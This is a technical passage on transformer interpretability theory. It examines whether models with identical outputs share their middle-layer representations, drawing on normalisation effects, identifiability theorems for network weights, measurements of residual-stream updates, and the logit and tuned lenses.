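Layer normalisation doesn't remove the nonlinear freedom in the middle layers, but it does make a spare direction harder to use, because writing to it lengthens the stream and shrinks every other entry that later blocks read. A model can avoid this by keeping the length constant. Suppose one model stores the fixed pair (1, 0) in two entries that no weights read, and a second stores (cos θ, sin θ) there, where θ depends nonlinearly on the text. The stream has the same length in both models, so the blocks read the same values in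 the other entries. A late MLP in the second model can turn the pair back to (1, 0) as accurately as its number of neurons allows. In the layers between, no matrix turns the first model's stream into the second's.

### Blocks that normalise after the addition

The original transformer of 2017 and BERT, Google's 2018 language model, normalise the stream after adding each layer's output to it. Treating a block as one addition, with RMSNorm and gains of 1, the rule becomes h_ℓ = (h_(ℓ−1) + u_ℓ)/r_ℓ, where r_ℓ is the root mean square of the sum. Applying it K times gives

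h_K = h_0/(r_1 r_2 … r_K) + u_1/(r_1 r_2 … r_K) + … + u_K/r_K.

The simple sum no longer holds, because each term now has a weight that depends on the text and on all the later blocks. If every update is as long as the state and at right angles to it, each block divides the state by about 1.41, and after ten blocks the embedding has shrunk by a factor of 32. Rotations of the whole stream still work, but the number g does not, because every block resets the length. Small updates still turn the state only slightly, so the states in the last few layers also stay close in direction to the final state.

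### Language models without layer normalisation

Heimersheim removed normalisation from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 blocks, by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average. The remaining operations are linear, and the neighbouring weights can absorb them. Replacing every LayerNorm at once broke the model beyond repair, but the model recovered when he replaced them a few at a time during further training on about 500 million tokens. Its average loss (the negative log probability of the correct next token) was 3.000 on held-out web text, against 2.966 for a copy he trained the same way with LayerNorm. On a second dataset, the Pile, the gap was 0.05, which he estimates is about what one would expect from shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

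In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives losses on the Pile, excluding texts with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
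| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The gaps are usually small, but some failures are large. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but its mean loss was 130.2 because it made extreme, confident errors on a few unusual texts.

The sum identity holds in its simple form again in these models, because f(x) is a fixed linear function of h_K(x) plus a shift. Suppose a model without LayerNorm had exactly the same output as one with it. By the theorem, its final representations would be a linear image of points on an ellipsoid, so they would have to lie on an ellipsoid too, although its architecture does not require it. Baroni and colleagues in effect trained for this property by penalising differences between tokens in the standard deviation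 of the final state, which pushes the states towards a sphere once each state's mean is subtracted.

Two models with similar losses can have very different residual streams at one position in their earlier layers. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stays between 300 and 500 without it. The share of attention heads that place at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell only from 55% to 45% without LayerNorm. However, the two models have different architectures, and their outputs are not equal. Without LayerNorm, the average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the model was overconfident.

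Models that keep only the final normalisation still seem to have slightly higher loss than models with LayerNorm throughout. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) removed the normalisations inside the blocks from all four GPT-2 sizes, kept the final one, and reached losses in the same range as models with no normalisation. The final normalisation alone puts the representations on an ellipsoid and limits matrices acting on the whole stream to rotations with a change of scale.

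### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons change the prediction mainly by lengthening the final state. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons in the last MLP, which have large output weights but hardly change any logit directly because they write in directions that the unembedding barely reads. The singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix, which measure how strongly it reads each of 768 perpendicular directions, drop almost to zero at about the 755th. Writing in one of the remaining directions increases r, so the normalisation divides all the useful entries by a larger number. Halving logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51 without changing the order of the tokens.

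To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced single neurons' activations with their averages, once letting the normalisation scale respond and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale did not significantly change the effect on the loss for 100 random neurons, but made it much smaller for six entropy neurons. One of these six matters most when a passage repeats and the model can predict it very confidently. Limiting that neuron to its average activation lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Similar neurons exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

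Baroni and colleagues' result fits this account. Replacing the activations of the three strongest such neurons with their averages raised the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm.

These neurons show a weakness in the linear theorem. Because the unembedding barely reads some directions, the diversity condition only just holds, and a tiny difference in log ratios can correspond to a large difference in the final representation. Normalisation recovers some of the lost information. We can split n(x) into a part v(x) that the unembedding reads and a part w(x) that it does not. Since |v|² + |w|² = d, fixing v also fixes the length of w, but not its direction. In GPT-2 Small, w has about a dozen dimensions, so two models could agree almost exactly on their probabilities while their w(x) point in unrelated directions.

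These neurons are also a problem for direct logit attribution, which assigns them almost no effect because it treats the scale as a constant. Baroni and colleagues measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recomputed the normalisation and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the attributed value. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect in the original model, 58% in the copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm and zero in the model without it.

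### Self-repair after an ablation

Researchers often test a part of a model by replacing its output and measuring how the prediction changes. The change is frequently smaller than the part's own term in the sum, which they call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that normalisation produces some of it without any other part responding. Let S be the normalisation scale before the replacement and S′ the scale after it, and let ΔDE be the change in the head's direct effect, its own contribution to the correct token's logit. If nothing else changes, then

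Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE.

Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so S′ is smaller than S and all the remaining terms grow. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, because the remaining 9.5 grows by 2%.

In Pythia, the attention layer and MLP of each block run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last block. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one such head in Pythia-160M with its output on unrelated text. Of the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, 91% had S/S′ above 1. Across several models and many layers, they estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity,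 and they warn that the number only indicates that the mechanism exists.

The rest comes from later blocks. In particular, a few neurons that normally write against the head's output write less when that output is missing. So trained models do sometimes offset a change in one block's contribution with a change in another's, which is possible because the updates are summed. The offset is incomplete, because the logit still changes on average, and it varies greatly from token to token. Two models with equal outputs would need it to be exact on every text.

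## What has been proved about earlier layers?

Two transformers can produce the same outputs but differ in their earlier layers, because one can write to a spare direction of the residual stream and later erase what it wrote. A theorem about earlier layers therefore needs a further assumption. One approach assumes that the later layers hardly distort distances. Another restricts the class of networks so that the function a network computes determines its weights.

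The proof for the last layer relies on the dot product f(x)·g(y), so it does not extend to earlier layers. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume that hidden concepts, such as a text's topic, generate both the text and its next token. If the text and the next token almost determine the concepts, and some further conditions hold, then f(x) is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the concepts given the text. The derivation solves the softmax formula for f(x), so it does not extend to earlier layers either. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the technique may also work for intermediate layers, but they do not prove it.

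At a middle layer, an unknown nonlinear function separates the vector from the probabilities. Nonlinear independent component analysis faces a similar difficulty, because it tries to recover independent hidden quantities from data that an unknown invertible function has mixed. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that this recovery is impossible in general unless the data have further structure, such as an order in time. They also give a simple example in which a computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of reports can determine μ and σ separately.

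Requiring the later layers to be invertible is not enough either. The second block in the cubic example was invertible, yet no linear map related the two middle layers.

### A bound from layers that nearly preserve distances

Nelson and colleagues limit how much the later layers may stretch or shrink distances. Write h(x) for the vector at the middle layer and P for everything the model computes between that layer and its output, so that the output is P(h(x)). The second model has h′ and P′. The map P is locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1+λ if, for any two nearby vectors a and b,

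|a − b|/(1+λ) ≤ |P(a) − P(b)| ≤ (1+λ)|a − b|.

With λ = 0.1, P lengthens short distances by at most 10% and shortens them by at most about 9%. With λ = 0, it preserves them exactly.

Theorem 1 of the paper, which Nelson and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, makes three assumptions:

- The two models have the same output for every x.
- P and P′ are smooth, have smooth inverses, and have a bi-Lipschitz constant of at most 1+λ.
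- In each model, the middle-layer vectors fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Then there is a rigid map U such that, for essentially every x,

|h′(x) − U(h(x))| ≤ c_d √(2λ + λ²) Δ.

Here Δ is the diameter of the representations, the largest distance between any two of the first model's middle-layer vectors. The constant c_d depends only on d, the dimension of the middle layer. The proof has five steps:

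1. Since the outputs are equal, P(h(x)) = P′(h′(x)). Undoing P′ gives h′(x) = T(h(x)), where T applies P and then the inverse of P′. The same function T works for every x.
2. P changes short distances by a factor of at most 1+λ, and undoing P′ changes them by at most that factor again. T therefore changes them by a factor of at most (1+λ)².
3. Divide the straight line between two vectors into short steps. Convexity keeps the line inside the region, so T lengthens the whole line by a factor of at most (1+λ)². The same argument for the inverse of T limits how much T can shorten a distance.
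4. No distance exceeds Δ, so T changes each distance by at most ((1+λ)² − 1)Δ, which is (2λ + λ²)Δ.
5. Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä proved in 2001 that if a map on a bounded region changes every distance by at most εΔ, it lies within c_d √ε Δ of a map that preserves all distances. Such a map is rigid.

The square root makes the bound much weaker than the small change in distances would suggest. For example, if the middle one of the points (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) moves to (0, 0.1), the two shorter distances change by only 0.005, because the move is perpendicular to the line through the points. Yet every rigid map leaves at least one of the original points 0.05 or more from its new position.

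### How small the distortion has to be

Nelson and colleagues give c_3 ≈ 18.8 for a middle layer with three dimensions. The bound then has these values:

| λ | Greatest lengthening of a short distance | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.27Δ |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.84Δ |
| 0.0014 | 0.14% | 1.00Δ |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.7Δ |
| 0.1 | 10% | 8.6Δ |
| 1 | 100% | 33Δ |

The bound is smaller than the diameter only if λ is below about 0.0014. Above about 0.002 it is uninformative, because any region of diameter Δ in three dimensions fits inside a ball of radius 0.61Δ, and moving one ball onto the other brings even two unrelated sets of vectors to within 1.22Δ of each other.

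The constant c_d grows quickly with the dimension d, and language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The paper's recursive formulas make c_d at least 14 × 5^((d−3)/2), which is about 3,900 for ten dimensions and more than 10^268 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. At that width the bound is useless for any λ that a real network could have, unless λ is exactly zero. A sharper theorem about near-isometries (maps that almost preserve distances) might have a much smaller constant. Nelson and colleagues also mention a related theorem by Friesecke, James and Müller, which leads to a bound on the average error instead of the largest.

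Nelson and colleagues argue that λ may be small in practice because of dynamical isometry. A network has this property if the singular values of its Jacobian, the factors by which it stretches small steps in perpendicular directions, are all close to 1. They cite evidence that weight decay, residual layers and some forms of normalisation push networks towards this state. They prove that if all the singular values lie within ε of 1, the bi-Lipschitz constant is at most (1+ε)/(1−ε). With ε = 0.1 this is 1.22. To guarantee a constant below 1.0014, ε would have to be below 0.0007. The evidence is for a tendency towards dynamical isometry and does not suggest that networks come this close to it. Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that this condition is difficult to test.

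### The autoencoder experiment

The theorem also predicts that models whose later layers distort distances less should agree more closely. A small experiment can check this trend even where the bound is too loose to be useful. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The encoder and decoder had three layers each, with a two-dimensional representation between them. The weight matrices were orthogonal, so only the activation functions could distort distances.

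The activation function was LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a leak α. With α = 1 the network is linear, and with α = 0 it is an ordinary ReLU network. The decoder's bi-Lipschitz constant is at most 1/α³, so a leak closer to 1 puts a tighter limit on how much the decoder can distort distances. The experiment used six leaks from 0 to 1 with ten seeds each, giving 60 pairs of autoencoders. The analysis excluded 11 pairs in which at least one autoencoder reconstructed the images poorly, based on a threshold from the runs with α = 0.9.

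For each remaining pair, they found the best rigid map between the two representations and measured the average error. They estimated λ from the decoder's response to ten random directions at each of 1,000 representations. The error fell towards zero as the estimated λ fell. The theorem requires the maximum λ over the representations, but using the average gave a similar trend. The trend also held when reconstruction was imperfect, which the theorem allows.

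The agreement with the theorem is only qualitative. Even at α = 0.9, the guaranteed constant is 1.37. The paper's formulas give c_2 ≈ 8.9, so the bound on the error is more than eight times the diameter. The fitted curve, a√(λ + λ²) + b, also has two free parameters.

The result at the linear end of the range also has a simpler explanation. With orthogonal weights, the best linear autoencoder keeps the two main directions of the data, which fixes the representation up to a rotation or reflection. Changing the leak alters the encoder as well as the decoder, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of λ.

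In a second version, Nelson and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each digit to test whether the differences between runs came from the arrangement of the classes, as in the image classifiers of Nielsen and colleagues. They trained 180 pairs, excluded five, and found the same trend, so the arrangement of the classes does not explain it.

None of their experiments compares the middle layers of language models.

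### Does a transformer meet the assumptions?

The paper's appendix briefly applies Theorem 1 to language models. It cites the linear theorem for the final representation, assumes the map from the middle layer has the required properties, and concludes that the middle layers agree up to a nearly rigid map.

This step has a gap because Theorem 1 assumes that the two models' outputs are equal, but the linear theorem provides only f′(x) = A f(x). The function between the middle layers then applies P, multiplies by A, and undoes P′. Its distortion depends on A as well as on λ, and the appendix contains no bound on A.

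The conclusion can fail when the middle layer is the final representation itself. In that case P is the identity and λ = 0, so the conclusion would require the two models' final representations to differ by a rigid map. But models with equal probabilities can have final representations that differ by any invertible matrix A, such as diag(10, 1).

We can repair the argument by assuming that A stretches and shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1+κ. The bound then becomes

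c_d √((1+λ)²(1+κ) − 1) Δ.

Final normalisation can make this assumption hold. If it is RMSNorm with gains of 1 and the representations do not lie on a cone, then A is orthogonal, so κ = 0.

But the same normalisation breaks another assumption. It has no inverse, because it maps h and 2h to the same vector. Restricting the middle layer to vectors with distinct outputs does not help if they fill a region of the whole space. RMSNorm sends every vector to the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer, and no smooth invertible map can lower the dimension of a region. If the vectors instead lie in a flat region with one dimension fewer, λ still cannot be zero, for the same reason that no flat map of the Earth shows all distances correctly.

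The small constant that normalisation layers add to the denominator makes them technically invertible, but the inverse can greatly magnify small changes in a vector's length. If the layer divides by √(r² + 10^(−6)) and a vector has r = 1, normalisation shrinks a small change in the vector's length by a factor of about a million, so 1+λ is at least a million.

Attention raises a different problem because the final representation depends on the middle-layer vectors at all earlier tokens, so no function P can compute the output from the last token's middle-layer vector alone. One solution is to join the middle-layer vectors at all positions into one long vector, and do the same for the final representations. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a width of 768, the middle layer then has 768,000 dimensions. This also weakens the conclusion, because the rigid map could mix the vectors of different tokens,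 and texts of different lengths would each have their own map.

Convexity fails because there are only finitely many texts of any given length, so their representations are separate points. This matters if the points form clusters, such as one for program code and one for English prose. Suppose that one model's middle layer has a single dimension, with values in the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4. Let T leave the first interval unchanged and send each z in the second to 7 − z. T preserves all distances within each interval, but no single rigid map matches T on both, because a rigid map must either keep the order in both intervals or reverse it in both. Without convexity, the theorem's local condition therefore allows a different rigid map for each cluster.

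The diameter Δ is also a problem. If the comparison includes the few positions with massive activations, such as the first token, Δ is enormous, and so is the permitted error at every ordinary token.

The condition λ = 0 can be more restrictive in a transformer than in an autoencoder. An autoencoder's decoder can be nonlinear even with λ = 0, because it can bend a flat two-dimensional sheet into a curved surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space without changing distances along the sheet, like rolling up paper. In a transformer, the middle layer and the final representation have the same width. If the middle-layer vectors at one token position fill a connected region of the whole space, a smooth map with λ = 0 from that region to the final representation must be rigid. The middle layer would then already be a rotated and shifted copy of the final representation, and the remaining blocks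 would only rotate and shift it.

The theorem would thus constrain only layers already close to the last one, much as the bound from small updates does. It is also consistent with the reparameterised models. In the cubic example, block 1 stretches distances near the input 3 by a factor of 28, and block 2 has to shrink them by the same factor, so λ is at least 27.

### Recovering the weights from the function

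A second way to constrain the earlier layers is through the weights. If two networks compute the same function on every input, and this forces their weights to match up to simple changes, their hidden layers must also match up to those changes.

A single neuron shows why this can work. The function y = a tanh(wx + b) is an S-shaped curve. Its height determines the size of a, its steepness then determines the size of w, and the position of its centre determines b/w. The signs of a, w and b can still be changed together, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Sussmann proved in 1992 that tanh networks with no superfluous neurons have unique weights up to such sign changes and the order of the neurons. Vlačić and Bölcskei extended the theory in 2021.

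*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) lists the feedforward networks for which such results exist. If a network has inactive or duplicate neurons, the results apply after this redundancy is removed.

| Activation function | Freedom left in each hidden layer |
|---|---|
| tanh | Order and signs of the neurons |
| A broad family of sigmoid-like functions | Order of the neurons |
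| t^m, with m large compared with the widths | Order and scale of the neurons |
| None (a linear network with hidden layers of equal width) | Any invertible matrix |

In the first three rows, each neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other, which is a far stronger match than a linear relation between layers. In the last row, if two networks compute the same function, each hidden layer in one matches the corresponding layer in the other up to an invertible matrix, the same freedom that the output theorem leaves in the final representation.

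ReLU networks are harder to identify. A ReLU neuron creates a kink in the network's function where the neuron's input crosses zero, and researchers use the positions of these kinks to recover the weights. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so the weights can at best be unique up to the order of the neurons and positive scaling. In 2020 Phuong and Lampert proved that if a network's layers never get wider from input to output, there is an open set of weights that are unique in this sense among generic weights, a class that excludes certain coincidences.

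Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two, and removed the restriction to generic weights. The set of functions that such an architecture can represent therefore has dimension equal to the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 25 parameters and 6 hidden neurons, so the dimension is 19.

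An open set of weights has positive volume, and small enough changes to weights in the set do not lead out of it. The set need not contain most of the weights, and the theorem does not show that training ends there. "Most" in the title refers to architectures. Grillo and Montúfar also prove that there is another open set where no neuron can be removed, yet a continuous family of different weights computes the same function.

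Two networks, each with two hidden layers of one neuron, show how this can happen. The first computes a = ReLU(x) and then y = ReLU(a − 1). The second computes a′ = ReLU(x − 0.5) and then y = ReLU(a′ − 0.5).

| Input x | First hidden layer, first network | First hidden layer, second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

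Both networks compute ReLU(x − 1) for every input, but no linear map, even with a shift, relates their first hidden layers. The first neuron's kink is at 0 in one network and at 0.5 in the other, and the neuron in the next layer outputs zero at both inputs, so neither kink affects the output. The kink can be anywhere below 1 if the next layer's bias changes to match.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, work out when this happens in networks with two hidden layers. If at least one second-layer neuron is active somewhere on a first-layer neuron's kink (a hyperplane in higher dimensions), every generic network with the same function has a first-layer neuron with a kink in the same place. A kink can therefore move only if no second-layer neuron is active anywhere on it. For architectures with a bottleneck, they describe all the generic weights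 that give the same function and derive a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two networks are equivalent.

They also construct deeper networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking each pair is not enough to prove that a deep network is identifiable.

### From the output's symmetry to every layer

Shahverdi and colleagues prove that if a network is equivariant and its weights are identifiable, up to inactive or duplicate neurons, then every layer is equivariant too. A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. For example, an image autoencoder is equivariant to mirroring if mirroring a photograph mirrors its reconstruction.

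The proof uses a second network whose first-layer weights are changed to read the mirror image of the input and whose last-layer weights are changed to mirror the result back. Because the original network is equivariant, the two changes cancel, and both networks compute the same function. By identifiability, their hidden layers then match up to the allowed changes, such as the order and signs of the neurons. The second network's hidden layers on a photograph are the first network's hidden layers on the mirrored photograph, so mirroring the input must reorder the first network's hidden neurons or flip their signs.

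Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. In the second half of training, they penalized the networks for departing from mirror symmetry. In networks whose first activation was tanh, the 64 first-layer neurons followed the prediction. Some responded to symmetric patterns, and others came in pairs whose patterns were mirror images, sometimes with the sign reversed.

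GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers. Networks that used it in the first layer deviated from this pattern, especially the autoencoder. Many of their neurons had a copy with all weights negated. Because GELU satisfies σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, such a pair can pass its input on unchanged, and the hidden layer need not respond to mirroring by reordering its neurons.

In a network with one attention layer of eight heads, two heads swapped roles when the image was mirrored. The paper acknowledges that these are qualitative examples from a few small networks, but they show that the choice of activation function affects whether the hidden layers follow the output.

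### Why the weight results do not yet reach transformers

Shahverdi and colleagues also describe what a recovery theorem for attention might look like. In a simplified model with only attention layers, the theorem would be expected to leave undetermined only the order of the heads and a separate invertible matrix multiplying each head's output. A proof exists for networks with one attention head per layer and no softmax. They call the problem open for deep networks with ordinary softmax attention. Grillo and Montúfar mention 2025 work by Tran and colleagues that has begun to classify the weight changes that leave a transformer's function the same. A recovery theorem would also have to show that no other weight changes do so.

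The simplified model has no layer normalisation and no skip connections, which carry the residual stream past each block unchanged. Shahverdi and colleagues expect skip connections to make networks less identifiable. For example, a block whose output weights are zero is idle. It leaves the stream unaltered, so the network in effect has one block fewer. Suppose one transformer has the blocks B_1, B_2 and an idle block, in that order, and another has B_1, the idle block and B_2. Their outputs are the same, but after two blocks only the first model's stream contains the update of B_2. The second model's layer 2 therefore matches the first model's layer 1, so a theorem about earlier layers might have to match layers with different numbers.

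Recovery theorems also assume equality on every real-valued input, whereas a language model receives sequences from a finite vocabulary. Agreement on the inputs that occur is a weaker condition. Consider the functions

y = 2 ReLU(x − 1.25) − ReLU(x − 1.5) and y = 3 ReLU(x − 1.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 1.75).

Both networks give 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs 0 to 4, and they agree on all other whole numbers. But at x = 1.5, the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. Outputs on whole numbers therefore do not determine where the kinks are, and no reordering or rescaling makes the two networks' weights match. Braun and colleagues showed with elephant-shaped representations that the hidden layer can vary widely on a finite dataset.

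Real models also agree only approximately, and exact recovery does not imply approximate recovery. Take a network that computes

y = ReLU(x) + 0.001 ReLU(x − a)

for inputs between 0 and 10. Changing a from 1 to 9 changes the output by at most 0.008, but at x = 9 it changes the second hidden neuron from 8 to 0. With exact outputs, the kink would reveal a. With outputs known only to within 0.01, a could be anywhere in the range. A stable version of the theorem would have to bound the difference between weights by the difference between functions. Gegenfurtner and colleagues cite a 2019 study of this question, called inverse stability, by Elbrächter and colleagues, which showed how strongly redundant the weights of ReLU networks can be.

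The exact counterexamples for transformers do not rule out a theorem for typical weights. The construction with a spare direction works only if the weights in between ignore that direction completely, and such weights occupy zero volume in weight space. The counterexample with an idle block is a similar exception. However, the hidden kink in the small ReLU networks remains after any slight change to the weights, so excluding exceptional weights might not be enough to prove a theorem for transformers either.

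## How far do earlier layers of a trained transformer differ from its last layer?

Both arguments for a constraint on earlier layers depend on conditions we can check inside a single model. The elementary bound on the mismatch between two models requires the last updates to be small relative to the final state, and the bi-Lipschitz theorem requires the later blocks to nearly preserve distances. Researchers have measured update sizes in several models and tested whether a tool fitted at one layer still works at another.

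### How large the updates are

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per block between blocks 5 and 41. Layer normalisation may be the reason, because each block reads only the normalised stream and so doesn't have the original length it would need to cancel an old vector exactly. It can more easily write a new vector long enough to dominate the old one.

Updates of different sizes can produce the same growth rate. Adding (0.045, 0) to the state (1, 0) lengthens it by 4.5% without turning it, while adding (0, 0.303) lengthens it by the same amount and turns it by 17 degrees. GPT-2 XL lies between these cases. If its attention and MLP outputs were perpendicular to the stream, their measured lengths would produce much less than 4.5% growth, so they must point partly along it. For example, an update 15% as long as the stream would turn it by 8 degrees while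 lengthening it by 4.5%.

The table shows the bound for two models with equal outputs, calculated from both angles. Each entry is the largest possible angle between one model's state and the rotated state of the other, assuming that the final normalisation makes A a rotation and that both models grow at this rate up to the last block. In the "same direction" columns, successive blocks keep turning the state the same way. In the "new directions" columns, each block turns it in a direction perpendicular to all earlier ones.

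| Blocks before the end | 17° per block, same direction | 17° per block, new directions | 8° per block, same direction | 8° per block, new directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34° | 34° | 16° | 16° |
| 2 | 67° | 47° | 32° | 23° |
| 5 | 169° | 73° | 80° | 36° |
| 10 | 180° | 100° | 161° | 50° |
| 20 | 180° | 131° | 180° | 70° |

Two unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries are usually about 90 degrees apart, so a bound above 90 degrees gives almost no information. Without an assumption about the directions of the turns, the bound is therefore useful for between two and five of the 48 blocks. If every turn were in a new direction, it would be useful for between 7 and 35, but equal outputs do not imply that every turn is in a new direction.

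Larger and newer models have smaller updates in their second half. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured the length of each update relative to the incoming stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school-level maths problems. The ratio stays steady through the first half, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers.

The paper predicts that updates get smaller relative to the stream with depth. At the start of training, each attention layer and MLP writes vectors of about the same length because its input is normalised, while the stream grows as these vectors add up. If the embedding and all updates had equal length and were perpendicular, the last of 80 blocks would add a vector only 11% as long as its input. Training could offset this with larger weights in later layers, but weight decay discourages them.

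The direction of the updates also changes near the middle. Through most of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, updates tend to point against the stream and erase part of it. In the second half they tend to point along it, which lengthens it more than it changes its direction. Both changes favour the bound. However, the bound is applied backwards from the output, so it must first cover the last few layers, where the updates are large again. The pattern varies between models. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B the later updates stay steadier than in the Llama models, and in Qwen 3 32B the early layers matter less than the late ones.

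Neighbouring states in Llama 3.1 70B often have a cosine close to 1, so they appear to agree more than they do in the table. The paper attributes these high cosines to the tendency of all a transformer's vectors to point in similar directions. For example, if every state contained the same component of length 3 and a text-dependent component of length 1, a block could replace the text-dependent component entirely, turning (3, 1, 0) into (3, 0, 1), and the cosine would still be 0.9.

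The paper also skipped single blocks and measured how much the later updates changed. Skipping a block in the second half changed them much less than skipping one in the first half, but affected the prediction for the current token just as strongly. Late blocks seem to make mostly independent corrections to the same prediction. This leaves the intermediate states less constrained than small updates alone would suggest, because two blocks that don't depend on each other's output can write in either order. The paper cites earlier studies which found that models are robust to swapping neighbouring layers.

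### Do later blocks preserve distances?

A small update can distort distances between states. Suppose one block adds (−0.1b, 0.1a) to the state (a, b), and another adds (0.1a, −0.1b). Both updates are a tenth as long as the state. The first block rotates every state by about 6 degrees and lengthens all distances by 0.5%. The second lengthens distances by 10% along one axis and shortens them by 10% along the other. After 16 blocks of the first kind, all distances are 8% longer. After 16 of the second kind, distances are 4.6 times as long along one axis and 0.19 times as long along the other.

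The theorem is informative only if the map from a middle layer to the output barely changes short distances. Even when the middle layer has three dimensions, the change must be less than about 0.14%. If the change is spread evenly over 16 blocks, each block must contribute less than 0.01%.

Measuring one block at a time cannot show whether a model meets this requirement. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes the Jacobian of each of 32 blocks for models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivative of the block's update. The paper passes one token's vector through an isolated block, so the result omits the influence of earlier tokens. Distortions can also build up from block to block. In ResNet-type image classifiers, which also have skip connections, *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) found that the singular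 values of whole stages were distributed very differently from those of the units inside them, with a few very large values in the stages.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) comes closer to the map that the theorem requires. It computes exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last block in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, on 96 prompts in several human and programming languages. It then estimates power laws for their singular values, in which the i-th largest is proportional to i^(−a) for some exponent a. The largest is then 100^a times the hundredth. If a = 0.5, this ratio is 10, and 1+λ must be at least √10, or about 3.2. For 1+λ to stay below 1.0014, a would have to be below 0.0007, which would make these hundred singular values almost equal.

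The comparison has two limits. The paper keeps only the 100 largest singular values, but λ also depends on the smallest. It also takes its Jacobians "one token ahead", which seems to mean that they measure how a change at one token affects the final vector at the next token. If so, the effect passes only through attention, and the Jacobians lack the identity matrix that the skip connections contribute at the token itself. They could then be far from isometries even if the Jacobian at a single token were close to one.

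For a given text, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the network up to each layer as a linear map and computes its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Three equal singular values give a stable rank of 3, while the values 10, 1 and 1 give 1.02. The stable rank falls steadily with depth. If each block only rotated the previous block's output, the singular values would not change, so the blocks must stretch some directions more than others. This also counts against near-isometry, but it does not give a value for λ because the linear map is not the network's true derivative.

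### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Even if the layers differ in their distances, they might still represent the model's prediction in the same coordinates. The logit lens tests this directly. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an earlier state:

p_ℓ(y | x) is proportional to exp(Norm(h_ℓ(x))·g(y)).

The logit lens applies a transformer's output layer to the residual stream after block ℓ, which gives the prediction the model would make if every later block added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 these predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer.

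*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logit lens works much less well in some other models. On a sample text, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. With tied weights, we would expect this at the input, because the residual stream starts at the token's own unembedding vector.

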